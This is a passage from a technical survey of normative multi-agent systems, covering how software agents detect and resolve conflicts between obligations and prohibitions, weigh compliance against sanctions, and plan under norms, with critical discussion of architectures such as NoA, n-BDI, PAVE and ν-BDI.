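*NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003) presents an architecture in which obligations motivate an agent to act, prohibitions restrict it and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. An obligation may require an action or a state of affairs. If it requires a state, the agent searches its library for plans that bring the state about. Each plan lists all its effects, including side effects, so the agent can compare them with its norms before it acts.

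Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, a paper from 2006, call a plan consistent with the agent's norms if it meets three conditions:

1. No current prohibition forbids the plan itself.
2. None of the plan's effects is a forbidden state.
3. None of its effects counteracts a state that the agent is obliged to achieve.

The agent applies this test to every plan that would fulfil an obligation. The obligation is strongly consistent if all the plans pass, weakly consistent if at least one passes, and inconsistent if none does.

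Their main example is a research agent that must analyse data for a company. Its contract forbids it to disclose the data or exceed its budget. One online service is free but makes users publish their data, while a commercial service keeps the data private but costs more than the budget allows. The obligation is therefore inconsistent, and Kollingbaum and colleagues suggest renegotiating the contract:

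| Change to the contract | Free service | Commercial service | Obligation to analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forbidden | Forbidden | Inconsistent |
| The client raises the budget | Forbidden | Allowed | Weakly consistent |
| The client allows disclosure | Allowed | Forbidden | Weakly consistent |
| The client does both | Allowed | Allowed | Strongly consistent |

Widening an obligation can also help. Suppose an agent can move block a or block b from one of two places to one of two others, which gives eight possible moves. The agent is forbidden to move block a but obliged to move it from place r, so both moves that would fulfil the obligation are forbidden. If the obligation instead allowed the agent to move either block from either place, the four moves of block b would violate neither norm, and the obligation would be weakly consistent.

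Later accounts differ on what NoA does with plans that fail the test. Yan and colleagues report that the original architecture excludes actions that violate norms, and that a later extension only labels them. But in 2006, Kollingbaum and colleagues wrote that NoA agents "do not filter out" such options. The agent receives the labels and can decide whether to honour its norms or act against them. They present this as a feature of NoA itself and cite a 2005 technical report for this kind of deliberation, so by 2006, at least, NoA labelled forbidden plans without excluding them.

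An agent can use the labels to determine whether it can comply, but not to choose which norm to break if it can't. In *Normative rational agents*, Tufiş and Ganascia added a way to choose. Their BDI agent applies NoA's levels of consistency to a new norm and also checks the norm against its current intentions. If it finds a conflict, it compares the consequences of the possible courses of action and avoids the one with the worst consequence, so it may adopt the new norm or break it. The designer has to supply the ranking of consequences. Tufiş and Ganascia found the design hard to evaluate quantitatively and illustrated it with a scenario inspired by science fiction.

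### Finding where two norms overlap

NoA looks for conflicts in an agent's plans. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, compare the norms directly. Their norms can contain variables, such as an agent, its role or a position on a map, with limits on the values that these can take. A prohibition conflicts with an obligation or permission if three conditions hold:

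1. *The norms unify.* Some way of filling in the variables makes the agent, role and action the same in both. For example, "no agent may deploy sensor s1" unifies with "agent 7 must deploy sensor s1" if the agent in the prohibition is agent 7.
2. *The limits are compatible.* At least one set of values falls within the limits of both norms.
3. *The norms overlap in time.* Both are in force at some moment.

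They illustrate this with two norms about placing a sensor on a grid, where X and Y give the position:

- Obligation: deploy s1 where 10 ≤ X ≤ 50 and 5 ≤ Y ≤ 45.
- Prohibition: do not deploy s1 where 5 ≤ X ≤ 60 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40.

The norms overlap where 10 ≤ X ≤ 50 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40. (The paper gives the upper limit of X as 60, and the 2017 survey repeats this, but the obligation stops at 50.)

### Narrowing one of the norms

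Vasconcelos and colleagues resolve the conflict by curtailment, which narrows one norm until the two no longer overlap. To narrow the prohibition, the system makes a copy of it for each limit in the obligation, and adds the opposite of that limit to the copy:

| Limit in the obligation | Opposite | What remains of the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| X ≥ 10 | X < 10 | 5 ≤ X < 10 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40 |
| X ≤ 50 | X > 50 | 50 < X ≤ 60 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40 |
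| Y ≥ 5 | Y < 5 | Nothing, because Y must be at least 15 |
| Y ≤ 45 | Y > 45 | Nothing, because Y can be at most 40 |

The two copies that still cover some positions replace the original prohibition. The agent may now deploy the sensor anywhere in the region that the obligation covers, but the prohibition still applies on either side of that region. This preserves more of the prohibition than cancelling it would.

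The system could instead use the same procedure to narrow the obligation. The agent would then be obliged to deploy the sensor only where 10 ≤ X ≤ 50 and either 5 ≤ Y < 15 or 40 < Y ≤ 45.

Because of these leftover strips, the agent may not need to change either norm. If the obligation means "deploy the sensor somewhere in this region", the agent can choose X = 20 and Y = 10 and comply with both. NoA would classify this obligation as weakly consistent, because some ways of fulfilling it are allowed. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume for simplicity that a norm applies to every value of its variables, although they say that obligations normally require only some value. Under their assumption, the agent would have to put a sensor at every position in the region. A system that uses the overlap test for ordinary obligations should therefore check for an allowed way to fulfil the obligation before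 it narrows either norm.

Narrowing can also use a lot of computing resources. Suppose a new norm conflicts with ten existing norms, and every norm has four limits. If the system narrows the existing norms, it creates at most 40 copies. If it narrows the new norm instead, each conflict may split every copy into four, producing up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, copies. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. They suggest limiting the number of copies or dividing the norms among separate activities.

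When the system removes a norm, it also has to undo any curtailment that norm caused. To do this, it keeps a history of every norm it has added, returns to the point before it added the removed norm, and adds the later norms again. This also takes exponential time in the worst case.

### A rescue in bad weather

Vasconcelos and colleagues detect indirect conflicts by giving the system rules that relate actions to each other. In their example, a military team must evacuate stranded workers. It must not fly helicopters, because the weather is bad, and it must not share intelligence from its drones. One rule states that evacuating people involves gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to the area and lifting them out. The system extends the obligation to each of these actions and detects that the team is both required and forbidden to fly.

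The team could ask a second team, whose helicopters can still fly, for help, but would have to share intelligence about the area. A new permission to do so would conflict with the ban on sharing. The system can narrow the flight ban to allow the flight to (40, 50), or narrow the sharing ban to let the team share information about that position with one contact in the other team. It shows the commander both options and lets the commander choose.

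Curtailment has the drawback here of leaving no violation to review. Once the system has narrowed the flying ban, a crew that flies to (40, 50) breaks no rule and faces no sanction, but the weather is as dangerous as before. If the crew knowingly violated the ban instead, the system would have a record of the violation, and somebody could review the decision.

Delegation can cause indirect conflicts too. In another example, a lieutenant who must carry out reconnaissance passes part of the task to a sergeant, who in turn obliges a soldier to conduct interviews as part of it. If another norm forbids the soldier to conduct interviews, the lieutenant's original obligation conflicts with that prohibition. The system can find this conflict by following the chain of delegation.

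### Choosing which norm gives way

The system still needs a way to choose which norm to narrow or break. Lawyers have long used three principles:

- *Authority* (*lex superior*): follow the norm from the more powerful source.
- *Recency* (*lex posterior*): follow the newer norm.
- *Specificity* (*lex specialis*): follow the norm that covers the narrower set of cases.

Vasconcelos and colleagues write policies that resolve a conflict by comparing the ranks of the norms' issuers or the times when the norms were declared. They also mention preferring the more specific norm, but do not formalise this. If no policy requires the system to narrow an existing norm, it narrows the new one, which is the opposite of favouring the more recent norm.

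The principles can all give different answers. Suppose a hospital robot is carrying a blood sample from ward 6 and has three instructions about where to take it:

| Issuer | Date | Samples covered | Destination | Principle that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | 2023 | All samples | Central laboratory | Authority |
| Hospital management | 2024 | Blood samples from ward 6 | Blood bank | Specificity |
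| Ward manager | This morning | All samples from ward 6 | Night desk | Recency |

Some researchers restrict when the principles apply. Santos and colleagues report that Murat Şensoy and others use recency only to decide between norms from the same authority, and specificity only between norms of the same organisation where the narrower one can count as an exception. Recency then doesn't apply in the hospital, because each instruction has a different issuer. Under specificity, the management's instruction takes precedence over the ward manager's, but not over the ministry's. Only authority can settle the conflict between the management and the ministry, so the robot goes to the central laboratory.

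Another solution is to rank the principles. A 2007 method by Andrés García-Camino and others applies three in a fixed order: recency, specificity and a number expressing each norm's importance. This always works if the order is complete, but the designer has to decide, for example, whether a new instruction from a ward manager should prevail over an old one from the ministry.

### Looking at all the conflicts together

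Settling conflicts one pair at a time may lead an agent to break more norms than necessary. Nir Oren and others addressed this in 2008 with a method that Santos and colleagues describe. The agent draws a graph in which each node is a norm and each line, or edge, joins two norms that conflict. It removes some edges by using its preferences, such as favouring norms from its boss or favouring obligations over prohibitions. It then drops norms until no conflicts remain, using one of three heuristics:

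- *Random choice.* Pick an edge at random, drop the norm with the lower priority, and repeat.
- *Largest compatible set.* Keep the largest set of norms that don't conflict with each other.
- *Preferred extension.* Treat norms as arguments that attack each other. Keep a largest set that has no internal conflicts and counterattacks every norm that attacks one of its members.

Suppose norm N conflicts with each of A, B and C, which are compatible with one another. An agent that keeps the largest compatible set keeps A, B and C and drops N, however important N is. If N has the highest priority, an agent using random choice drops A, B and C in turn and keeps only N. The preferred extension depends on what "largest" means. Santos and colleagues compare the number of norms, which again selects A, B and C. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who note that the preferred extension is similar to their own method,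 require only that the set can't be extended. Under that definition, N alone also qualifies if the attacks run in both directions.

*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2025) continues this approach with methods that aim to preserve the most important and most relevant norms. Graph colouring gives connected nodes different colours, so norms that share a colour in a conflict graph are compatible. Jiminy, a later design that handles disagreements among stakeholders, is also based on argumentation.

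With numerical weights, which Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz used in 2018, an agent can consider both the number of norms and their importance. In the simplest version, the agent adds up the weights of the norms that each option would violate and chooses the option with the lowest total. Suppose the ministry's instruction has a weight of 5, the hospital management's 4 and the ward manager's 2. Going to the central laboratory, as the ministry instructs, violates the other two instructions, for a total of 6, compared with 7 for the blood bank and 9 for the night desk. But if the ward manager had also chosen the blood bank, its total would be only 5, and the robot would go there instead. Under a ranking by authority, two weaker norms could never outweigh a stronger one.

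Adding up weights makes sense when the norms protect similar things, such as small amounts of money or time. It is riskier when one norm protects a person's life, because enough minor norms together could outweigh it. The designer also has to choose the weights, and a small change can reverse the decision. In the original case, raising the management's weight from 4 to 6 would send the robot to the blood bank.

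### What existing methods cover

The survey by Santos and colleagues lists 28 papers on detecting conflicts, several of which describe versions of the same design. According to their table, 15 of the methods check for conflicts at design time, before the system runs, and 13 check at run time. Eighteen of the methods can find at least some indirect conflicts. Most resolution methods rank the norms, while others change a norm, as curtailment does. Şensoy and others instead have the agent look for a plan that makes one of the norms expire.

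The main gap is that every detection method in the survey considers only two norms at a time. An agent might have three reports due in two hours, each taking an hour to write. It can finish any two on time, so a check of each pair finds no conflict, but it can't finish all three. N-2APL's scheduler would detect that one report doesn't fit, but it handles only conflicts over time and prohibited effects.

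The methods are also hard to combine. Santos and colleagues found no consensus on what a norm should contain, and some papers resolve conflicts without explaining how to detect them. Detecting indirect conflicts requires a description of how actions are related. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume this description is available but acknowledge that preparing one for a realistic setting is not trivial. If the description omits a side effect, the agent will miss any conflict that the side effect causes.

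### Checking before or during operation

If people find a conflict at design time, they can rewrite the norms. One method in the survey, developed by Stephen Fenech and others, translates electronic contracts into an automaton, a model of the possible sequences of actions. If a sequence reaches a point where every option violates a contract, the contracts conflict. The researchers proved that their procedure always finishes and finds every conflict that their contract language can express.

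A designer can check for conflicts in advance, but only among norms that already exist. Kollingbaum and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee an agent will never face a conflict, even in simple scenarios, because its roles and contracts change. Checking everything in advance may also take too long. Dorian Gaertner and others proved that guaranteeing freedom from conflict at design time is computationally intractable for their model, in which agents' actions create new norms.

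Run-time checks involve only the norms in force, but the agent may have little time and nobody to consult. The designer also has to give it, in advance, a way to choose between conflicting norms. Designers should therefore check a factory robot's fixed safety rules thoroughly before it starts work, while an agent that signs new contracts every day also needs run-time checks.

An agent can also check a contract for conflicts just before accepting it. The survey describes a method by Vasconcelos and Norman in which two rules in a contract conflict if they can take effect together and would create conflicting norms. NoA also checks a new norm against its current ones before adopting it. With such a check, the research agent would discover the problem with the free service before promising to publish the data, while it could still ask its client for a larger budget.

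## When does an agent decide to break a norm?

An agent with two incompatible norms has to break one of them. A commuter that skips the ticket to save money could comply, but chooses not to. BOID settles such cases with an order of priority that the designer fixes in advance. Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013) argue in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making* that fixed orders suit controlled environments with foreseeable situations, but that elsewhere the agent has to weigh compliance at run time.

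### From obedience to rebellion

The simplest way to decide is to apply one rule to every norm. Agents of a design called Normative KGP, for example, always follow their norms when these clash with their goals, so they would buy a ticket even if nobody ever checked. Fabiola López y López, Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno gave agents a choice of strategies, most of which depend on sanctions or rewards. Criado and colleagues list five of them:

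| Strategy | Norms the agent obeys | Does it buy a ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | All norms with a sanction | Yes, because there is a fine |
| Pressure | Norms whose sanction would harm it | Only if the fine would hurt |
| Opportunistic | Norms that benefit it | Only if having a ticket is to its advantage |
| Greedy | Norms with a reward | Only if the railway rewards ticket holders |
| Rebellious | None | No |

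These rules need little information, but they are crude. A fearful agent would pay 3 for a ticket to avoid a fine of 1, and none of the five rules accounts for how often inspectors board the train.

Guido Boella and Leonardo Lesmo modelled the enforcer of a norm as another agent, with its own motives and a limited ability to detect and punish violations. In their model, an agent may violate a norm because it can't comply, it has a conflicting goal, nobody is likely to notice, or the enforcer may notice and do nothing. Boella and Lesmo proposed a utility function to combine these factors, but Criado and colleagues found too little detail about how to define it.

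### Comparing the fare with the expected fine

An agent that wants to keep its average costs low should violate a norm if

gain from violating > probability of detection × sanction

Suppose a ticket costs 3 and the fine is 60. If inspectors check 2% of journeys, riding without a ticket costs 60 × 0.02 = 1.20 on average, so the agent saves money by breaking the norm. If they check 8%, it costs 4.80, and the agent should buy a ticket. The break-even rate is 3/60, or 5%. It falls to 4.8% if a passenger who is caught must also buy a ticket.

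Risk aversion is one reason an agent might comply below the break-even rate. A risk-averse agent prefers a certain small loss to a gamble with the same average loss. A common way to represent this is to let each additional unit of money matter less than the one before, for example by valuing a budget at its square root. An agent with 100 to spend then breaks even at a detection rate of 4.1%. An agent with 64 breaks even at 3.2%, because a fine of 60 would leave it with only 4. At a detection rate of 4%, with the same fare and fine, the richer agent would ride without a ticket and the poorer one would buy one.

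Reputation has a similar effect. If an agent would pay 15 to avoid a record as a fare-dodger, getting caught costs it 75 in total, and the break-even rate falls to 4%.

The agent also has to estimate the detection rate, which is hard to learn from experience. If inspectors check 5% of journeys, an agent has a 36% chance of making 20 journeys without being checked. If it then concluded that nobody checks tickets, it would misjudge the number its decision depends on.

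### Sanctions that last, and sanctions that adapt

The comparison so far covers a single journey, but some sanctions, such as a ban or a place on a blacklist, also change what the agent can do later. Moser Fagundes and others have used Markov decision processes to model these sanctions. A Markov decision process describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the reward or cost along the way. Its solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. A norm-aware version also includes the norms, the chance of detection and the effects of each sanction. According to Criado and colleagues, an earlier design by Fagundes and others also compared the expected utility of the states that follow from obeying a norm and from violating it.

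A lasting sanction can reverse the decision in the ticket example. Suppose inspectors check 4% of journeys, and a passenger caught without a ticket must pay 60 and stay off the trains for the next ten journeys, which then cost 8 each by ride-sharing. An agent that never buys a ticket is caught once every 25 train journeys on average. Over those 25 journeys and the ten that follow, it pays 60 + 80 = 140, or 4 per journey, while buying a ticket costs 3. Without the ban, riding without a ticket would cost only 2.40 per journey, so a risk-neutral agent buys a ticket only when the ban is added to the fine.

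Whoever sets the sanctions may not know the agents' attitudes to risk. With a detection rate of 4%, the railway needs a fine above 75 to deter risk-neutral passengers, but a lower fine would deter cautious ones, and it doesn't know how many of each it has. Henrique Lopes Cardoso and Eugénio Oliveira studied this problem for electronic contracts. Their system adapts its sanctions to the population of agents to secure a certain level of compliance without more control than necessary, since agents may sign fewer contracts if the penalties are too heavy. Because the sanctions can change, an agent that relies on an old fine may make the wrong decision.

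### Willingness to comply in n-BDI

An agent often can't be certain that a norm applies, and it may care about things that have no price. Criado and colleagues' n-BDI architecture gives each belief a degree of certainty and each desire a degree of strength, both between 0 and 1. *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, describes an early version that selected norms by their coherence with the agent's other attitudes. The agent built a graph of the norms and attitudes with positive and negative links, then divided them into accepted and rejected sets to maximize the total weight of the satisfied links. The later version calculates the agent's willingness to comply with each norm instance separately.

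The main example is a firefighter in a burning building, under a norm to abandon the rescue when the situation becomes too risky. The agent decides as follows:

1. *Salience: how important is the norm?* Three experts rate its importance at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others, which produces a salience of 0.64. A plain average would be 0.58.
2. *Relevance: does the norm apply?* The agent is certain that it is on duty as a firefighter but only 50% sure that the situation counts as risky. It multiplies these figures by the salience: 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.
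3. *Willingness: is compliance worthwhile?* The agent lists the consequences of complying and of violating, each with a probability p and a desirability d between −1 and 1. Sanctions and rewards count among the consequences. It then calculates:

 willingness = (Σpd / Σp if it complies) − (Σpd / Σp if it violates)

If the firefighter leaves, it has a 50% chance of surviving. If it stays, it has a 25% chance of saving another victim. It gives both outcomes a desirability of 1. Leaving is certain to end the rescue and staying is certain to continue it, but the firefighter is indifferent to these consequences, so they have a desirability of 0. Its willingness to leave is therefore 0.5/1.5 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.13. This exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the agent forms a desire to leave, with a strength of relevance times willingness, or 0.04.

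Unlike ordinary expected utility, this formula divides by the sum of the probabilities, so the result depends on how many neutral consequences the designer lists. Suppose the designer adds that a firefighter who leaves will certainly return to the station, and that the agent is indifferent to this. The first term becomes 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, the willingness drops to zero, and the agent no longer forms a desire to leave, even though nothing about the danger or the victims has changed.

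Criado and colleagues tested the design on grids with sides of 3 to 10 squares, where a new fire started in every round. One comparison agent had no norms. Another followed a fixed rule, leaving when more than 31% of the neighbouring squares were on fire. The n-BDI firefighters had one of three personalities: "empathetic", which valued its own life and the victims' equally; "coward", which gave the victims half the weight; and "brave", which gave itself half the weight. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for every combination of grid size, door size and number of victims.

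| Firefighter | Victims saved | Firefighter survived | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| Fixed rule | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
| n-BDI, empathetic | 87.83% | 76.80% | 66.76% |
| n-BDI, coward | 84.22% | 79.80% | 66.17% |
| n-BDI, brave | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

The victims column compares the number of victims each agent saves with the average number a firefighter without norms could save. Success is the product of the two survival rates.

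Having any sensible rule for leaving accounts for nearly all of the improvement over having no norms. The best n-BDI agent beats the fixed rule by less than four percentage points, and its willingness calculation also considers the distance to the door, the distance to the nearest victims and whether the agent is already carrying somebody, all of which the fixed rule ignores. A fixed rule that used the same information might have closed the gap. The brave agent did much worse than the fixed rule, so graded reasoning can give poor results if the designer chooses the wrong weights.

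### Adding shame and fear

Criado and colleagues thought that sanctions and goals could not fully explain why people obey norms. Drawing on the social theorist Jon Elster, they built a second formula in the 2013 paper from three factors, each with a value between −1 and 1:

willingness = (w₁ × self-interest + w₂ × expectations + w₃ × emotions) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

- *Self-interest* is how much the agent wants what the norm requires.
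- *Expectations* are the sanctions and rewards that it expects from others.
- *Emotions* combine shame at breaking the norm, which equals the norm's salience, with hope or fear about what a violation would cause.

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ represent the agent's personality. If the result is above a threshold, the agent complies. If it is below the negative of that threshold, the agent deliberately does the opposite of what the norm requires. In between, it ignores the norm and carries on as before.

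One example is a route-planning assistant that also recommends a speed. The norm is that drivers must slow down in heavy rain. The assistant's user likes to show off a fast new car, so self-interest is −0.9. Fines in the area are low, so expectations are 0.25. The norm has the highest possible salience and the user dreads an accident, so the emotional factor is 1. With equal weights, the willingness is (−0.9 + 0.25 + 1)/3 = 0.12, just above the threshold of 0.1, so the assistant recommends slowing down. Without the emotional factor, the result would be −0.33 and the assistant would recommend speeding up.

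The formula for fear has a flaw similar to the one in the firefighter's calculation. The agent weights each feared consequence by its probability, then divides by the total probability. If there is only one such consequence, its probability cancels out. The assistant believes that failing to slow down has a 25% chance of causing an accident, but its fear would be the same at 1% or 99%.

Criado and colleagues compared seven personalities, one for each combination of the three factors, over 1,000 runs with random norms and goals and another 1,000 runs of the rain example. In the rain example, assistants driven only by self-interest never complied. Those driven only by sanctions usually complied, but ignored the norm where fines were low. Those driven only by emotions nearly always complied. The most obedient personality combined sanctions with emotions.

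These results mostly follow from how the researchers set up the formulas. Shame, for instance, can only favour compliance, so agents that feel it obey more norms. In the random runs, agents driven by sanctions chose to violate norms as often as to obey them, because a random "sanction" was as likely to be something they wanted as something they feared. The experiments show that a designer can predict how each personality will behave. The researchers planned a separate test with human participants to see whether the decisions match those of real users.

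### The objection that a norm is not a price

An agent that compares the fare with the expected fine treats the ticket norm as a choice between paying 3 for certain and paying 60 occasionally. It ignores the norm's authority. For a passenger who accepts that authority, the rule is itself a reason to buy a ticket, and the fine is there for people who don't accept it. Criado and colleagues make the related criticism that agents that respond only to sanctions and rewards have no motivation to comply when they lack information about enforcement.

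The two kinds of agent can differ in behaviour as well as in motives. Suppose the detection rate is 10%, so that a cost-comparing agent buys a ticket. A service then offers warnings about inspectors that would reduce the rate to 2%. Riding without a ticket would now cost 1.20 on average, so the agent should be willing to pay up to 1.80 per journey for the warnings. An agent that accepts the norm has no use for them. Before the service appeared, both agents bought tickets, so a designer could not have told them apart by watching them.

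There is a good case for cost comparison in open systems, because a fine can influence agents whatever their values. Some norms also work much like prices. A customer may reasonably choose to pay an invoice late with a 5% surcharge, and the seller may have set the surcharge with that choice in mind. But the usual formats for norms don't distinguish a fee from a fine. "Do this or pay 60" could describe either, and an agent that reads only the rule and its sanction can't tell whether paying settles the matter or whether it has done something wrong.

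Designers can give norms weight beyond their sanctions in several ways, but each has limits. The emotional factor makes a norm count in an agent's decision even when no inspector is present, and its strength depends on the norm's importance, not the size of the fine. But shame is added to the same sum as the other factors, so enough self-interest can outweigh it. If the small fine in the rain example were abolished, the willingness would fall to (−0.9 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.03, and the assistant would ignore a norm of the highest importance.

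In Winikoff and colleagues' commuter example, valuings represent support for public services as a discount on the ticket, so riding without a ticket would still be the better deal if the fine were low enough. N-2APL agents rank sanctions against goals instead of adding up costs, but the sanction is still their reason to comply.

A fixed priority for obligations, as in a social BOID agent, fully answers the objection, because the agent buys a ticket regardless of the fine. But as in the driverless taxi example, such an agent can't make an exception for an emergency. To do that, it would need a test that separates emergencies from convenience.

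### PAVE: a test before the weighing

In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) propose such a test for generative agents, which are simulated characters controlled by a large language model. The name stands for the design's four modules: perception, assessment, verdict and emulation.

1. *Perception* turns the scene into a structured description. It includes nearby dangers with their distance and severity, what other agents are doing, and how far away any authority figure is.
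2. *Assessment* gives five scores from 1 to 100: the risk of punishment, how others behave, what others think one should do, the benefit of a violation, and its legitimacy.
3. *Verdict* compares the legitimacy score with the agent's personal threshold. If the score is lower, the agent must comply, whatever the other four scores are. If it is high enough, the model weighs the other four and decides.
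4. *Emulation* turns the verdict into actions, which may break only the rule in question. Nearby agents can see what happened and take it into account later.

A violation earns a high legitimacy score only if it meets three conditions. It must be necessary, because complying would cause real harm. It must be proportionate, meaning no larger than needed. There must also be no lawful way to achieve the same result. The taxi with the dying passenger could pass this test, while the taxi in a hurry fails the first condition. The language model sets each character's threshold after reading a description of that character. The thresholds ranged from 40 for a fashion designer who trusts her own judgment to 75 for a retired teacher who respects rules.

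Yehia and colleagues tested ten such agents in a simulated town with traffic lights, one-way streets and crossings. They used three scenarios, four language models from 2024 and five runs of each combination:

- *Fire.* Eight agents have to escape from a burning café, and the way out leads through a red light. Two others are far away.
- *Fire with officers.* Traffic officers stand at two points on the escape routes and tell agents to wait or turn back.
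- *Peer pressure.* Two agents are 15 minutes late for a meeting and see other pedestrians cross on red.

The researchers compared PAVE with a version in which low legitimacy no longer forces compliance, and with an ordinary generative agent that has memory and planning but none of the four modules. With GPT-4o as the language model, the agents behaved as follows:

| Behaviour | PAVE | Without the legitimacy rule | Ordinary agent |
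|---|---|---|---|
| Break a traffic rule to escape the fire | 81% | 86% | 12% |
| Break an unrelated rule during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obey a traffic officer | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Cross on red when late | 4% | 39% | 58% |

PAVE agents broke no rules before the fire. They started following the rules again about 42 seconds of simulated time after leaving the danger zone, and the two distant agents complied throughout. Many ordinary agents queued at the red light while the café burned. Their architecture rates the importance of events on a scale that favours social milestones such as a break-up, so it gave the fire an average of 29 out of 100. PAVE's perception module rated the same events at 86.5. Thirty human evaluators rated the plausibility of excerpts from the agents' reasoning on a seven-point scale, giving PAVE 5.78 and the ordinary agent 3.42.

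The comparison with the ordinary agent is less impressive than it looks, because PAVE's prompts already contain the answers to the test cases. The legitimacy prompt states that neither time pressure nor the behaviour of others can justify a violation. It also includes a fire two tiles away as a worked example, with a score of 92 for running a red light. The action prompt warns against taking a parked bicycle during an escape. The results therefore show that language models can apply these instructions consistently, but not that they can recognise a legitimate exception that the prompts don't describe. The version without the legitimacy rule is a fairer comparison. It still receives the legitimacy score but may override it, and its late commuters crossed on red ten times as often, so making the score binding clearly matters.

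The peer-pressure test has another weakness. In the prompt, the score for others' behaviour is the share of nearby agents who comply, and a high score favours compliance. But in the published record of one run, the score rises from 50 to 75 when the agent sees two people cross on red. The score should have fallen under that definition, and its rise gave the agent an additional reason to wait.

The scenarios are also a weak test of the personal thresholds. In the published runs, a nearby fire scores about 90 and being late scores about 14, so every threshold between 40 and 75 leads to the same decision. The thresholds would matter in cases with middling scores, such as a parent rushing to collect a sick child. Yehia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test disputed emergencies or conflicting authorities.

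PAVE only partly answers the norm-as-price objection. An agent whose legitimacy score is too low won't break the norm, however large the benefit or small the risk of punishment. But a traffic officer's authority affects the decision mainly through the risk of punishment. In one run, the fashion designer flees the fire with a legitimacy score far above her threshold. She stops when an officer comes within four tiles and her risk score reaches 73, before the officer has given her any instruction. When the officer waves her through, the risk falls to 60 and she crosses. The simulation records this as a violation, although an officer's permission would normally make the crossing lawful.

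## How does an agent plan under obligations and prohibitions?

An agent that weighs one act at a time can miss violations that result from a sequence of acts. *BDI reasoning with normative considerations* gives an example in which emergency services respond to a flood in area 1. They plan to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to another area, and then send in emergency staff from a third area. A norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Area 2 is safe at the start, but isolating area 1 makes it unsafe, so evacuating people there violates the norm. Sending in the staff makes area 2 safe again, so checking only the final state would also miss the violation.

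NoA's consistency test would not help in the flood example, because it compares a plan's effects with the norms in force when the agent chooses the plan, and here the plan itself activates the ban. To notice this, the agent has to work through the plan step by step and update its norms as it goes.

### Simulating each version of a plan

ν-BDI, the design in *BDI reasoning with normative considerations*, does this for plans in an agent's library. A library plan usually has blanks, such as "evacuate area X to area Y", and the agent can fill them in several ways. Meneguzzi and Luck's earlier agent could only suppress plans, but a ban on evacuating people to area 2 is no reason to give up evacuation.

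*Nu-BDI*, an earlier paper on the same design by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, therefore attaches constraints to norms. These constraints limit the values that can fill a norm's blanks, so one norm can replace a long list of more specific ones. For example, once a high-risk area X has been cleared, the agent must send emergency staff there from an area Z, where X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3. If X is area 1, the staff must come from area 2, 3 or 4. Curtailment, described earlier, narrows limits of this kind when norms conflict.

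When an event calls for a plan, the agent takes these steps:

1. It updates its beliefs and works out which norms are active.
2. It finds the plans that suit the event and lists every way of filling their blanks.
3. It simulates each version one action at a time, updating its beliefs and active norms after each action.
4. It counts the norms that each version fulfils and violates.
5. It adopts the version with the highest utility.

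The flood plan has six versions. Here the score is the number of norms fulfilled minus the number violated:

| Evacuate to | Send staff from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to send nearby staff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
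| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends staff from area 4. If it had suppressed the whole plan because some versions violate the ban, it could not have used this version, which complies.

The full formula also includes the value of the plan's goal:

utility = base utility + (norms fulfilled × w₁) − (norms violated × w₂)

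The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how obedient the agent is. If the base utility and w₁ are both zero, every violation makes the utility negative, and the agent can discard a version of a plan as soon as it violates a norm. With a high base utility, an agent may violate a norm to reach an important goal. Meneguzzi and colleagues had used a separate step to select compliant plans, and let the agent violate norms selectively if it could not otherwise achieve its goal. The later method ranks all the plans instead.

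The formula gives every norm the same weight, so a minor violation counts as much as a serious one. Rewarding fulfilment also lets a plan gain points for dealing with a hazard it created. The best version in the table gets one of its two points for keeping people out of area 2, which its own first step made unsafe. An equally good plan that left area 2 safe would score lower. Setting w₁ to zero avoids this problem.

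The designers implemented ν-BDI in a working agent and tested it on an evacuation scenario. They concluded that computation stayed "within reasonable bounds" with the extra reasoning. The agent limits computation by simulating only to the end of a library plan, so it can't determine whether it will fulfil an obligation that is still open at that point.

### Building norms into a planner

If every plan in the library has serious drawbacks, an agent can use a planner to construct a new one. A planner starts with a description of the current state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has effects and preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal.

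Panagiotidi adds norms, such as her rule about red lights, to this search. She gives the planner her temporal-logic conditions for violation and repair in two ways:

- *Conditions on the path.* The planner receives the norms as constraints on the sequence of states that a plan passes through. This requires a planner that can handle such constraints.
- *Extra facts in the planning problem.* The status of each norm becomes part of the state, like the position of the car. Crossing on red then has the additional effect of making the norm violated, and paying the fine has the effect of repairing it.

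Panagiotidi tested both methods in a scenario based on traffic laws and connected her planner to agents written in 2APL. An earlier version, which she developed with Javier Vázquez-Salceda and Frank Dignum, used the existing planner Metric-FF. According to *BDI reasoning with normative considerations*, this version looked for plans that reached the goal and left as few violated norms as possible unrepaired. A driver who ran a red light and paid the fine could therefore do as well on this measure as one who waited.

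### Choosing among goals as well as norms

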